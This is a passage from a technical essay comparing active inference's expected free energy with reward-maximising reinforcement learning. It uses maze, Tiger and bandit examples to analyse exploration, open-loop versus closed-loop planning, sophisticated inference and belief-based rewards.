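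The exact figures for the noisier maze assume that an arm gives a new result on each move. "Cue, then left" and "cue, cue" each give 0.693 nats of information in total. A rat that stays in the left arm gets two results. They agree 82% of the time, leaving it about 99% sure of the prize side, and disagree 18% of the time, leaving it as unsure as it was at the start. Its information gain is 0.514 nats. The joint scores are −0.693 for the cue plans and −0.514 for staying left, so the cue still scores better, but its lead has shrunk from 0.325 to 0.179.

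Double counting can also change which plan the rat chooses. Suppose reaching the cue takes both moves, so the rat sees it only at the end. The per-step sum is then 0.693 for the cue and 0.736 for two visits to an arm, so the rat goes to the arm. The exact values are 0.693 and 0.514, and with those it goes to the cue. Per-step scoring favours plans that repeat a weakly informative observation over plans that make a decisive one.

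### Why an observation earns a score

An agent that scored plans by expected reward alone would give no separate credit for visiting the cue, whatever rewards were attached to states.

Let b be the agent's belief and r(s) the reward for being in state s. The expected reward is Σₛ b(s) r(s). This is linear in b, which means that a belief halfway between two others has an expected reward halfway between theirs. Now suppose the agent is about to make an observation. Its belief will probably move, but it can't say in advance which way. The updated beliefs, weighted by the probability of the observation that would lead to each, average out to the present belief:

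Σₒ P(o) b(s | o) = Σₒ P(o, s) = b(s)

Expected reward is linear in the rat's beliefs, so on average the cue doesn't change it either. With c = 1, going left has an expected reward of 0 for a rat that doesn't know where the prize is. After the cue, the expected reward will be either 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, which still averages to 0.

Entropy isn't linear. Plotted against the belief that the prize is on the left, it is an arch that rises from zero at one end, where the rat is sure of the right side, to 0.693 in the middle and back to zero at the other end. A function with this shape is called concave. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a concave function over several points is never more than its value at the average of those points. The updated beliefs average out to the present belief, so

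Σₒ P(o) H[b(s | o)] ≤ H[b(s)]

The two sides are equal only if no possible observation would change the belief. The difference between them is the information gain, which lowers a plan's expected free energy. For the rat at the cue, entropy falls from 0.693 to 0 whichever way the cue points.

Expected free energy leads to exploration because any observation that could change the agent's beliefs improves a plan's score at the step where it occurs, whether or not the agent later uses it. Under expected reward, an observation adds nothing at that step, although it can raise later rewards if the agent can choose its actions after seeing it. The difference arises because expected free energy is a nonlinear function of the agent's beliefs. Rewarding an RL agent for each nat of entropy it removes from its beliefs would have the same effect.

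The information term in expected free energy affects behaviour only when some plans would teach the agent more than others. In linear-Gaussian models, a standard choice for tracking and control, states and observations follow linear equations with Gaussian noise of a fixed size. An observation therefore reduces the agent's uncertainty by the same amount wherever the agent goes. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* finds that the information term is constant in this case, so an agent minimising expected free energy has no reason to explore. The agent has a reason to explore again if the noise depends on the state, for instance if a sensor works better in some places than in others.

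### Why exploration stops

Information gain can't be negative, and it falls to zero when no observation would change the agent's belief. Schwartenbeck and colleagues note that the agent's preferences then determine its choice. The rat reaches this point after one look at the cue.

With less reliable evidence, the change is gradual. The doctor's first test offers 0.193 nats of expected information. If it comes back positive, a second test would offer 0.126. After another positive, her belief is at 0.94 and a third test would offer 0.045. Once a test offers less than the penalty for another day's delay, she treats. If the second test had contradicted the first, her belief would have returned to 0.5 and another test would again be worth 0.193. So the agent explores less as it becomes surer and more if the evidence unsettles it, whereas some ε-greedy agents explore less on a timetable because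 their designers lower ε over time.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues tested this in a second maze, where a cue reveals whether the risky arm will pay 75% or 25% of the time. When the odds changed at random between trials, the rat visited the cue first on nearly every trial, because what it had learned last time was out of date. When the odds stayed at 75%, it visited the cue for about the first third of the 32 trials, until it was confident of the odds, and then went straight to the risky arm. When the researchers removed the term for information about hidden states, the rat had no reason to prefer the cue to its starting point. It settled on the safe arm and never learned that the risky one was better.

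They also compared a rat that valued only information about states with one that valued only information about parameters. With no cue and unknown odds, the state-seeking rat kept choosing the safe arm, because results from the risky arm were ambiguous and gave it no information about hidden states. With a cue and odds that changed every trial, the parameter-seeking rat did badly, because nothing it learned in one trial applied to the next. An agent needs both terms if it doesn't know in advance which kind of uncertainty it will face.

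Exploration may not stop by itself, depending on how the designer writes the model. Suppose the agent knows that a coin is fair. If the model treats heads or tails as random noise in what the agent sees, each toss has zero information gain. If the model treats the face of the coin as a hidden state that the agent discovers by looking, every toss gives 0.693 nats, because each one creates a new state to discover. The agent learns nothing lasting in either case. Fully observed problems are of the second kind. Da Costa and colleagues show that expected free energy then rewards the entropy of future states, which they interpret as keeping options open. This preference for unpredictable outcomes doesn't fade as the agent learns its model.

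### What information is worth

This does not show that exploration is worth the lost reward. The visit to the cue scored 0.693 nats because of how uncertain the rat was. The preference scale c cancelled out of every sequence at the first move, so the rat has the same reason to visit the cue whether the stakes are small or large.

A score that simply adds information to preference doesn't seem to match how animals treat information. Schwartenbeck and colleagues discuss an experiment in which monkeys could choose an option that told them early how much water they would receive, though knowing didn't change the amount. The monkeys preferred this option more strongly when more water was at stake, whereas the additive score predicts the same preference for any amount. The researchers could reproduce the monkeys' behaviour only by letting precision rise with the amount of water.

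The mismatch matters more when gathering information carries a penalty. Suppose that visiting the cue lowers the rat's log-preference by 0.15, and that c is only 0.1. Knowing the prize side can raise its expected log-preference by at most 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which is less than the penalty. But visiting the cue scores better by 0.325 on the per-step scores and by 0.179 on the exact ones, so the rat visits it. If the penalty is instead 0.5 and c is 3, knowing the prize side could raise expected log-preference by 2.4, but a rat that scores fixed sequences goes straight to an arm.

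## Can a fixed sequence of actions use what exploration reveals?

An agent that commits to a fixed sequence chooses every action before it sees anything, so it can't use what it finds. The best plan in the maze is "go to the cue, then to the arm it points to", but a rat that chooses among fixed action sequences can't consider that plan. It can only consider sequences such as "cue, then left" and "cue, then right", each of which wins half the time.

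A fixed sequence of actions is an open-loop plan. In a closed-loop plan, later actions depend on the states the agent reaches or the observations it makes along the way. Nuijten and de Vries apply this distinction to the futures an agent considers within a single planning horizon, before its next move. Whether the agent also replans after each real observation is a separate question.

### Choosing before or after the observation

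For now, a plan's score counts only reward, not information gain. If the rat has one move left and believes with probability b that the prize is on the left, going left is worth 0.8c × (2b − 1), going right is worth the negative of that, and going to the cue is worth 0. The better arm is therefore worth 0.8c × |2b − 1|. Plotted against b, this value forms a V that is zero at b = 0.5, when the rat thinks both arms are equally likely to hold the prize, and rises to 0.8c at b = 0 and b = 1, when it is certain.

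An open-loop planner averages over what the cue might show and then chooses an arm. A closed-loop planner chooses an arm for each thing the cue might show and then averages:

open-loop value of the cue = max over arms of the average = max(0, 0) = 0

closed-loop value of the cue = average of the max over arms = 0.5 × 0.8c + 0.5 × 0.8c = 0.8c

With c = 3, the closed-loop value of going to the cue is 2.4. Going straight to an arm is worth 0 under either method, so the closed-loop planner goes to the cue even though its score has no term for information.

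Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, write the two methods for any partially observable problem. Let V(b, d) be the best value available from belief b with d steps left, and r(b, a) the expected reward of action a. Without discounting, their equations are:

open-loop: V(b, d) = maxₐ { r(b, a) + V(b after a, d − 1) }

closed-loop: V(b, d) = maxₐ { r(b, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) × V(b after a and o, d − 1) }

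The closed-loop value is never lower than the open-loop value. Each plan's expected reward is linear in the belief, so the maximum over plans is convex, like the rat's V. By Jensen's inequality, the average of this maximum over the updated beliefs is at least its value at their average. The expected reward of any single sequence is still linear, so observations add nothing to it. The gain comes from taking the maximum after the observation.

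Laouar and colleagues call the difference between the two values the value of information, a definition they take from Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. It can be zero even when information gain is positive. Suppose the doctor's best choice is to treat whenever the chance of infection is above 10%, and her test will move her belief from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8. The test's information gain is 0.193 nats, but its value is zero because she will treat whatever the result. In such cases an open-loop plan loses nothing. Laouar and colleagues use this to save computation, with a planner that ignores observations wherever doing so would lose only a small fraction of the closed-loop value. They prove that the total loss grows at most in proportion to that fraction.

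### Why replanning comes too late

A rat that scores action sequences but replans after every move collects 0.8c on average once it has seen the cue, even though it assigned no value to visiting the cue. As in the two-room example with the random landing, replanning happens too late to change the value the rat gave its first move. Nuijten and de Vries make the same point.

One way to measure the difference is to attach a penalty to the cue and increase it until the rat stops going there. All five planners below replan after every move and take the best-scoring option.

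| Planner | Lead of the cue over an arm | Lead when c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences, reward only | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed sequences, expected free energy (exact) | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| Fixed sequences, expected free energy (summed by step) | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Closed-loop, reward only | 0.8c | 2.400 |
| Closed-loop, expected free energy | 0.8c + 0.179 | 2.579 |

The stakes enter the decision only in the closed-loop rows.

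With no penalty, a planner that scores sequences by expected free energy behaves like a closed-loop one, because a sequence that leads by any margin is chosen. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* reports this in a T-maze where the agent moves only between neighbouring locations and plans four steps ahead. Over 200 episodes, agents using either standard sequence scoring or sophisticated inference visited the cue and won every time. Agents using two planners without information terms never visited the cue and won 48% and 52% of the time.

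Deterministic moves aren't enough to make plans and policies equally effective, although the paper attributes the tie to the maze's deterministic moves. Moves are also deterministic in the table above, yet the planners no longer tie when the cue's penalty is between 0.325 and 2.4. The rat has to react to the cue's reading, which it can't predict even though it can predict its own movements perfectly.

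### What holds for sequences

Da Costa and colleagues ask when an active inference agent maximises reward. They assume a finite horizon and an agent that knows the transition probabilities and the reward function, and they begin with the case where it also sees the state. They turn the reward into a preference prior:

C(s) ∝ exp(β R(s))

The number β does the job of the preference scale. The expected free energy of an action sequence is then the KL divergence of its predicted states from this prior, which works out as

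G = −β × (expected reward) − (entropy of future states) + constant

Their Lemma 14 concerns the limit in which β grows without bound, which they call the zero-temperature limit. In that limit, any sequence that minimises G also maximises expected reward among all sequences. If several sequences have the same maximum expected reward, the one with the highest entropy of future states minimises G. The proof uses the fact that β multiplies the reward but not the entropy, so when β is large enough, entropy affects only the choice between sequences with equal expected reward.

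A finite β is enough in any particular problem. With five states and three steps, for example, the entropy of the future is at most 3 ln 5, or 4.83 nats. If the best sequence earns at least 0.1 more than any other, a β above 48.3 ranks it first.

Theorem 15 covers the standard scheme, which gives each action the total probability of the sequences that begin with it. In the same limit, this scheme is Bellman optimal for a horizon of 1, meaning that no state-action policy does better from any state. With one step to go, each sequence is a single action, so the agent takes the action with the lowest G. By Lemma 14, this action maximizes expected reward.

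They argue that the scheme falls short for longer horizons because it doesn't coincide with backward induction. Backward induction evaluates an action assuming the agent will act well afterwards, whereas the standard scheme counts every possible continuation, including ones the agent would never choose. They don't give a counterexample, but the two-room problem is one. There, an agent that scores sequences picks the alternative that wins 70% of the time over a random move that would let it win every time, whatever the value of β.

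The standard scheme has two faults, and only one remains as β grows without bound. The first comes from adding up the weights of all plans that start with the same action. Suppose that action A has three continuations with total rewards of 2, 0 and 0, that action B has three that each give 1.5, and that nothing is random. The best plan starts with A. At β = 1, A gets a weight of e² + 1 + 1 = 9.4 and B gets 3 × e^1.5 = 13.4, so the agent takes B. Once β exceeds about 2.1, it takes A. The second fault, which remains at any β, is that a fixed continuation can't respond to chance. It doesn't arise if the agent sees the state and nothing is random, and the standard scheme is then optimal in the limit at any horizon. "Not beyond a horizon of 1" therefore means that there is no general guarantee, and many longer problems cause no trouble.

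### Sophisticated inference

*Sophisticated Inference* replaces the list of sequences with a recursion. The agent considers an action, then each observation that might follow, then what it would believe after that observation, and then what it would do next given that belief. Writing u for the action and o for the latest observation:

G(o, u) = risk + ambiguity of the next step + average of G(o′, u′)

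The average runs over the next observations o′ that the agent expects after u, and over its own next actions u′, each weighted by the probability

Q(u′ | o′) ∝ exp(−G(o′, u′))

This last expression gives a probability for each action after each observation. The agent works out its belief from the observations, so Q maps beliefs to actions and is a policy in the RL sense.

In the maze with c = 3, the rat gains 0.693 nats of information by going to the cue first. After either reading, the indicated arm is worth 2.4, staying at the cue 0 and the other arm −2.4. The rat expects to choose these 91%, 8% and 1% of the time, for an average of 2.17, so the cue scores −(0.693 + 2.17) = −2.86. Going to either arm first scores −0.514. If the rat samples its first move from these scores, it goes to the cue 84% of the time, compared with 44% when it sampled from the nine sequences. The recursion also stops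 the rat from counting the same information twice. After reading the cue, its belief is certain, so it expects to learn nothing more from the arm.

The weighting makes the rat allow for its own future mistakes, so it values the second move at 2.17 instead of 2.4. Da Costa and colleagues use a version in which the agent assumes it will always take the best-scoring action later.

The paper introduces the recursion with a game much like the maze. Every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, so the game confounds agents that plan open-loop. For this reason, the paper describes the game as designed to confound agents that follow Bayesian decision theory. But that theory also allows closed-loop planning, and an agent that plans this way assigns a payoff of 0.8c to starting with the cue.

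Its simulations also leave the comparison a little unclear, because the two simulated rats differed in how far ahead they planned as well as in how they planned. A rat made two moves in each of 32 trials, with a cue that was right 95% of the time. When visiting the cue carried a penalty of 1, the rat that planned recursively over both moves still went there. The comparison rat, which looked only one move ahead, stayed at the start and learned nothing. The table of leads suggests that the conclusion would hold if both rats planned two moves ahead, because a penalty of 1 would deter a two-move sequence planner but is well below what would deter a closed-loop planner.

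By Theorem 16, the recursive scheme is Bellman optimal on any finite horizon, again as β grows without limit. The proof works backwards. With one step left, the scheme is the one covered by Theorem 15. If the agent already acts optimally from the second step on, its whole policy is optimal when its first action maximises expected reward given how it will act later. With a large β, the reward term again outweighs the entropy term, so the scheme chooses such an action. In this limit the recursion is backward induction, with entropy breaking ties.

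Da Costa and colleagues prove an equivalent of Lemma 14 for hidden states. If the agent's inference is exact, the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) restates this as a finding that open-loop plans chosen by expected free energy also maximise reward, but this holds only among open-loop plans. In the maze, every sequence has an expected reward of 0, so they all maximise it, and the rat still misses a plan with an expected reward of 0.8c.

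Da Costa and colleagues then carry over the results about horizons: the standard scheme maximises reward over one step but not in general over more, while the recursive scheme does so over any finite number of steps. They don't prove this separately, but the step looks sound because a planner can treat the belief as the state. A bigger concern is their warning that the published form of sophisticated inference doesn't generally meet the exactness condition, because it approximates to save computation. The simulated rats also stopped searching any branch whose probability fell below 1/16, so they could miss an unlikely observation that leads to disaster a step later.

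From these results, Da Costa and colleagues conclude that sophisticated inference "will vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most reward maximisation tasks. The theorems can't establish how common tasks with such an advantage are, and the two schemes do equally well in the T-maze run. The limit also removes most of what is distinctive about active inference, because when β is large enough, information matters only for choosing between plans that are otherwise tied.

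### The Reactivity Maze

The Reactivity Maze tests the objective and the form of the plan separately. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* introduced it, and Nuijten and de Vries later reused it with one more method. Five positions form a ring, and the goal is chosen at random from two of them. Each move succeeds with probability k/4, where k is a setting from 0 to 4, and otherwise the agent falls into a safe sink and stays there. A separate cue location reveals the goal, but when the agent leaves the cue it lands on a random position in the ring.

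The reward comes at the end:

- 1 for being on the goal with the knob at 4
- −1 for being elsewhere on the ring with the knob at 4
- 0.33 for being in the sink
- −0.33 for being outside the sink with the knob below 4

A small prior penalty also discourages the cue action.

With the knob at 4, guessing the goal without the cue is worth 0 on average. Visiting the cue and then making the move that fits the landing position is worth 1. But an open-loop planner has to choose that last move in advance, and any fixed move from a random position reaches the goal one time in five, for an average of −0.6. If it considers only expected reward, it therefore ranks the cue below guessing and well below the sink at 0.33, while a closed-loop planner ranks the cue first.

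Nuijten and de Vries ran six methods for 100 episodes each. Four of them fit a probability distribution over future states and actions by gradient descent. The first uses only the model and the preferences, and the second adds a correction so that the agent doesn't assume chance events will turn out in its favor. The third uses the information terms of expected free energy. The fourth has the same information terms, but its later actions can't depend on states. The other two methods, standard sequence scoring and sophisticated inference, come from pymdp. All six plan three steps ahead and replan after every step.

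| Method | Information terms | Later actions can respond | Visited cue | Reached goal | Ended in sink | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | no | yes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.330 |
| Preferences, corrected for luck | no | yes | 0% | 44% | 0% | −0.120 |
| Information terms, state-dependent actions | yes | yes | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0.967 |
| Information terms, actions cut off from states | yes | no | 100% | 1% | 43% | −0.060 |
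| Standard sequence scoring | yes | no | 55% | 12% | 46% | 0.065 |
| Sophisticated inference | yes | yes | 100% | 95% | 0% | 0.927 |

"Reached goal" means the full reward, with the knob at 4. The gap between 98% and 95% is within the margin of error.

The agent in the fourth row went to the cue in every episode and gained almost nothing from it, so seeking information isn't enough. In this experiment, the objective made agents seek the cue, and the closed-loop form let them benefit from it. Sophisticated inference uses tree search and the best gradient method doesn't, so the advantage doesn't depend on tree search.

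Replanning helped the fourth agent less than one might expect. Once it has landed on the ring, it knows where it is and where the goal is, and a single fixed move would get it there. Part of the reason may be the action it chooses one step earlier, when it has read the cue but doesn't yet know where it will land. If it compares fixed continuations at that point, going for the goal still has only a one-in-five chance of success, so it may start turning the knob down and damage its chances before it lands.

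That can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier test gave a different result. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* ran the maze for 200 episodes with a slightly larger penalty on the cue. Standard sequence scoring visited the cue 66% of the time and reached the goal 61% of the time, so replanning let it use most of what it learned. The two closed-loop methods with information terms scored 100% and 94%, much as before. Closed-loop planning has an advantage in both tests, but the 12% figure depends on details of the setup that neither paper isolates.

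The 44% row doesn't show that an agent without information terms has no reason to visit the cue, though Nuijten and de Vries read it that way. A closed-loop planner that maximized only reward would value the cue route at 1, less the small penalty, and the sink at 0.33. Their agent gives the cue no value because its plans let later actions depend on its location and on the goal itself, whether or not it has visited the cue. It therefore plans as if it will know the goal anyway. For a planner to value the cue correctly, its later actions must depend on its belief, which changes only when it observes something. None of the six methods combines a reward-only objective with plans of that kind.

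### What is left of the claim about sequences

Da Costa and colleagues' main example of why active inference goes beyond state-action policies was that exploring before exploiting is better than the reverse. A fixed sequence of actions can put exploration first, but it can't make the later actions depend on what the agent found, and without that the order hardly matters. For example, "cue, then left" explores first but wins no more often than going left straight away.

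Wei proves that a time-indexed policy from beliefs to actions can always match the expected free energy of the best action sequence. An open-loop planner ignores future observations, so the actions so far determine the belief it predicts at each step. Pairing each action with the belief that precedes it therefore turns the sequence into a policy.

Active inference researchers improved their own method with sophisticated inference, which replaces the fixed list of actions with a rule for what to do after each observation. As they acknowledge, in the zero-temperature limit this recovers Bayes-adaptive RL, a form of RL that plans over beliefs. A map from beliefs to actions can do more than a map from visible states to actions, but RL has used maps from beliefs for decades.

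## Does a reward-maximising agent explore without a bonus?

A reward-maximising agent explores without a bonus if it plans over its beliefs. Most RL agents instead estimate how much reward each action leads to and favour the action with the highest estimate. This gives them no reason to try an action that looks worse, so their designers add a rule that makes them try it.

### Rules that add exploration

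An agent is choosing between two slot machines. Machine A has paid out 60 times in 100 tries and machine B once in 2 tries, so the agent estimates their payout rates at 0.6 and 0.5. It has good evidence about A and almost none about B, which could easily be the better machine.

The simplest exploration rules ignore this difference. An ε-greedy agent makes a fraction ε of its choices uniformly at random, regardless of the evidence. A softmax agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × estimate), so it chooses actions with nearly equal estimates almost equally often.

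Entropy-regularised RL builds randomness into the objective. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm of this kind, maximises the expected sum of

r(s, a) + α H[π(· | s)]

where H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in state s, and α sets how much randomness is worth. The best policy is a softmax over long-run values. But the entropy in this formula measures how unpredictable the agent's own behaviour is, which has nothing to do with how much it has left to learn. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, get a similar objective by treating control as a problem of inference. They note that it produces only random exploration, whereas expected free energy adds information gain.

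Other rules respond to what the agent doesn't know. An optimistic agent scores each action as if it were about as good as the evidence plausibly allows. The classic version, UCB1, picks the action with the highest value of

average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action and t is the total number of tries. The second term is an upper confidence bound's margin for error, and it shrinks as n grows.

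Bonus methods add a term to the reward itself, so an agent that plans ahead will also travel to unfamiliar places:

- A count bonus is κ/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state or action and κ is a weight.
- A prediction-error bonus is a weight times the squared error in the agent's prediction of what it sees next.
- An information-gain bonus is a weight times D[belief about the model after the observation ‖ belief before]. The algorithm VIME (2016) uses this.

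The information-gain bonus is the novelty term of expected free energy, except that VIME calculates it after the observation instead of averaging over possible observations beforehand. Prediction error is a worse measure of what the agent doesn't know. Even if the agent's estimates for both machines are right, the squared error in predicting a payout averages 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B, and further tries don't lower it because payouts are random.

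Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, draws one possible model at random from the agent's belief and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. When the agent is uncertain, the draws vary widely, and so do its actions.

The table shows how each rule treats machine B, and what would change if B had paid out 100 times in 200 tries. B's estimated payout rate would still be 0.5, but it would be based on much more evidence.

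| Rule | B tried 2 times | B tried 200 times |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | B 5% of the time | B 5% of the time |
| Softmax, β = 5 | B 38% of the time | B 38% of the time |
| UCB1 | B | A |
| Count bonus, κ = 0.2 | B | A |
| Information-gain bonus, weight 1 | B, narrowly | A |
| Thompson sampling | B 36% of the time | B 5% of the time |

The weights matter. With κ = 0.1, the count-bonus agent would choose A in both cases.

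A rat can respond to uncertainty and still skip the cue in the maze. With Thompson sampling, it randomly draws a hypothesis that the prize is on the left or on the right, then goes straight to that arm. An optimistic rat assumes that whichever arm it is considering holds the prize, so it also goes straight to an arm. A bonus for information about which side holds the prize does favour the cue, as does information-directed sampling, another RL method, which chooses the action with the lowest ratio of squared expected loss to information gain.

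### Maximising reward over beliefs

These rules stand in for a calculation that is usually too large to do exactly. Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra set it out for hidden states in 1998. They treat the agent's belief b as the state of a new decision problem, the belief MDP. Its reward and transitions are:

- R(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), the expected reward of action a under the belief
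- P(next belief | b, a) = the probability of the observation that would produce that belief

Bayes' rule determines the agent's next belief once the observation arrives, so the next belief is uncertain only because the observation is. The belief summarises everything relevant in the agent's history, so a policy that maps beliefs to actions can do as well as one that uses the full history. The reward function has no term for gaining information.

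A reward-maximising agent explores without a bonus in the Tiger problem, a standard test of planning with hidden states. A tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. At a 50/50 belief, opening either door is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. After listening once, the agent is 85% sure, and opening the door that seems safer is worth −6.5. Listening loses 1 but raises the expected reward from opening a door by 38.5, so a reward maximiser listens. It keeps listening, because a rule of opening a door only when reports for one side outnumber those for the other by three finds the safe door 99.5% of the time. This rule earns 5.16 on average, after subtracting the losses from about 4.2 listens.

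Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, tested agents that planned six steps ahead on this problem. The agent that maximised reward alone opened the safe door 99.5% of the time and earned an average reward of 5.15. The agent that minimised expected free energy had the same success rate and earned 5.23, a difference within the margin of error.

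The agent listens because its best achievable reward is a convex function of its belief, like the V-shaped curve that explained why the closed-loop rat went to the cue. In Tiger, if b is the probability that the left door is safe, the expected reward for opening a door immediately is 110b − 100 for the left door and 10 − 110b for the right. Plotted against b, the larger of the two forms a V whose lowest point is −45, at b = 0.5. Listening from there moves the belief to 0.15 or 0.85, where the V is higher.

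The same reasoning covers an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Michael Duff developed in a 2002 thesis, the state consists of the physical state and the agent's belief about those probabilities. Suppose one machine is known to pay 55% of the time and another is untried, with every payout rate equally likely. The untried machine's estimated rate is 50%. A success would raise the estimate to 2/3, and a failure would lower it to 1/3.

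| Tries left | Value of starting with the known machine | Value of starting with the untried one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.100 | 1.108 |
| 3 | 1.658 | 1.725 |

With one try left, the agent chooses the known machine. With two or more, it chooses the untried machine first, even though that machine looks worse, because it can stay after a success and switch after a failure. The information is worth more when more tries remain.

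*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) splits the value of a situation into the value of opportunity and the value of information. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. The value of information is the extra return the agent can expect because of what it has learned.

Exact solutions soon become impossible because the number of possible beliefs grows so quickly with the number of steps. Arthur Guez, David Silver and Peter Dayan's planner (2012) simulates possible futures, drawing one model from the agent's belief for each. VariBAD (2019) trains a neural network on many related tasks to compress the agent's experience into an approximate belief, and trains a policy that takes this belief as input. The trained policy gathers information in a new task because doing so led to reward in earlier ones. During training, though, the agent relies on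 the ordinary random exploration of RL to discover that gathering information leads to reward.

### Information with and without a use

A reward maximiser that plans over beliefs values information only as a means to reward. Expected free energy also gives information intrinsic value, whether or not the agent can use it. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* describes information gain in active inference as "an intrinsic objective". On its last try, an active inference agent still credits the untried machine with 0.193 nats of novelty, even though it can't use what it would learn. If a payout is worth c nats and a failure nothing, the agent picks the untried machine whenever 0.05c is less than 0.193, or c is below about 3.9.

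The T-maze shows the same difference if we change only the value of a loss, from −c to 0. The cue is then worth the same as a loss, instead of halfway between a loss and a win. A rat that goes straight to a random arm earns 0.5c per move on average, or c over the two moves. A rat that goes to the cue first earns nothing on the first move and an average of 0.9c on the second.

| Planner | Score for going straight to an arm | Score for going to the cue, then an arm | Visits the cue when |
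|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop, reward only | c | 0.9c | never |
| Fixed sequences, expected free energy (summed by step) | c + 0.736 | 0.5c + 1.061 | c < 0.650 |
| Closed-loop, expected free energy | c + 0.514 | 0.9c + 0.693 | c < 1.788 |

The scores for expected free energy have their sign reversed, so higher is better. The information figures come from the earlier maze. Among fixed sequences, staying at the cue for both moves scores 1.386 and is best when c is below 0.650, so the threshold for the first move stays the same. After reading the cue, the rat replans and goes to the correct arm.

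At c = 1, the closed-loop active inference rat visits the cue and wins an average of 0.9 times per trial, while the reward maximiser goes straight to an arm and wins an average of once. At c = 3, both go straight to an arm. With three moves instead of two, going straight to an arm would earn an average of 1.5c and visiting the cue first would earn 1.8c, so the reward maximiser would also visit the cue at any positive c. Its choice depends on whether enough moves remain to use the information.

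The extra visit in the two-move maze is a mistake only if reward is all that matters. If the prize will be in the same place tomorrow, a rat that looks only two moves ahead undervalues the cue, and an intrinsic reward for information partly corrects this. A reward maximiser could include tomorrow's benefit directly by planning further ahead.

### Putting information into the reward

Some tasks have learning as their goal. A robot that has to find out where someone is in a building has no particular state to reach, so an ordinary reward on states and actions can't describe its task. In 2010, Mauricio Araya-López and colleagues extended POMDPs to cover such cases with the ρ-POMDP, in which the agent maximises the expected sum of

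R(s, a) + ρ(b)

where ρ is a reward that depends on the belief. Minus the entropy of the belief is one natural choice for the robot. If ρ is convex, so is the value function. Cooper and Velasquez say that the value function also remains piecewise linear, but that needs ρ to be piecewise linear too. Entropy is a smooth curve, so solvers that work with straight pieces have to approximate it.

They prove that recursive expected free energy is a ρ-POMDP with information gain as the belief-dependent reward. The proof reverses the sign of the recursion and reads off the terms. An action that makes an observation then has the value

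−price + information gain + average value of the best next action

and an action that commits to an answer has its expected reward. They prove this first for problems where the agent observes for a while and then commits, and then for problems where it also moves around, provided that looking and moving leave the hidden state as it was. A scan of a bridge satisfies this condition, while drilling into it does not.

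Information gain has a weight of 1, and Cooper and Velasquez present this as the main practical benefit because designers have to tune the weight in other bonus methods. But a weight of 1 is meaningful only if the reward is in nats. In Tiger, they use the rewards of 10 and −100 directly as log-preferences, which implies an agent that expects to open the safe door e¹¹⁰ times as often as the tiger's. Dividing all rewards by ten would leave the task unchanged but make information gain count ten times as much relative to reward. When they varied the weight from 0.01 to 200, a weight of 0.5 or 1 earned the most reward in each of the five tasks for which they list the best value, so 1 is a good weight for rewards on the scale they chose.

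The information term helps when the planner can't look far enough ahead. In one task, agents planned two steps ahead and could give up some reward to inspect an arm before choosing among four. Reward-only planning earned 5.65 on average and chose the best arm 70% of the time, and adding the information term raised these to 6.27 and 87%. A reward-only planner that looked ahead to the end would earn at least as much as any other agent, so the term is compensating for the short horizon. The term can also lower reward. In a simulated inspection of eight components, the agent with the information term diagnosed 87.9% of them correctly, compared with 73.0% for reward-only planning. However, it scored −20.60, while reward-only planning scored −17.85.

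Wei points out that information gain differs from the usual ρ. Minus entropy is convex in the belief, so an agent always does better to know more. Information gain is concave, because an agent that already knows the answer has nothing left to learn. In the maze with c = 0.5, a closed-loop rat that minimises expected free energy values starting at 50/50 at 0.693 + 0.45 = 1.143. It values starting with certain knowledge of the prize side at only 0.9, because it goes to the correct arm twice and learns nothing. The rat therefore chooses a maze whose prize side it doesn't know over one whose prize side it does, and wins half as much. It does so whenever c is below 0.77. Wei describes such agents as potentially "distracted" from task rewards.

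### Wei's bound

Wei's 2024 analysis writes both frameworks as belief MDPs in order to compare them. Standard expected free energy becomes a belief MDP with the reward

expected log-preference of the next observation + information gain

and with transitions that ignore the observation, so that the next belief is simply the agent's prediction. The reward-optimal agent's belief MDP has no information gain, but its transitions take the observation into account. Wei also considers a naive agent that has neither the information gain nor the observations in its plans. Sophisticated inference has both, and according to Wei it would match the reward-optimal agent exactly were it not for the information term.

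The main theorem concerns how much discounted reward the naive agent and the active inference agent lose compared with the reward-optimal one. All three update their beliefs as they act, and their models are correct. Rewards shrink by a factor γ per step. The bounds are

naive agent: loss ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (C + 1)γR/(1 − γ)² × I

active inference agent: loss ≤ the same − (C + 1)/(1 − γ) × I

Here I is the average information gain per step under the reward-optimal policy, and R is the largest possible absolute reward. C limits how much more often the agent visits any combination of belief and action than the reward-optimal agent does. ε measures how far the naive agent's choices fall short in the situations the reward-optimal agent reaches. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and C = 1, the terms containing I are 180 × I for the naive agent and 160 × I for the active inference agent.

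The theorem needs three conditions. First, the preferences must be strong enough that an observation raises the agent's expected log-preference by more than it reduces the remaining information gain. Second, the active inference agent's shortfall, in the sense of ε, must be no larger than the naive agent's, which assumes part of what one would like to prove. Third, every step must yield at least 2 nats of information for all three agents.

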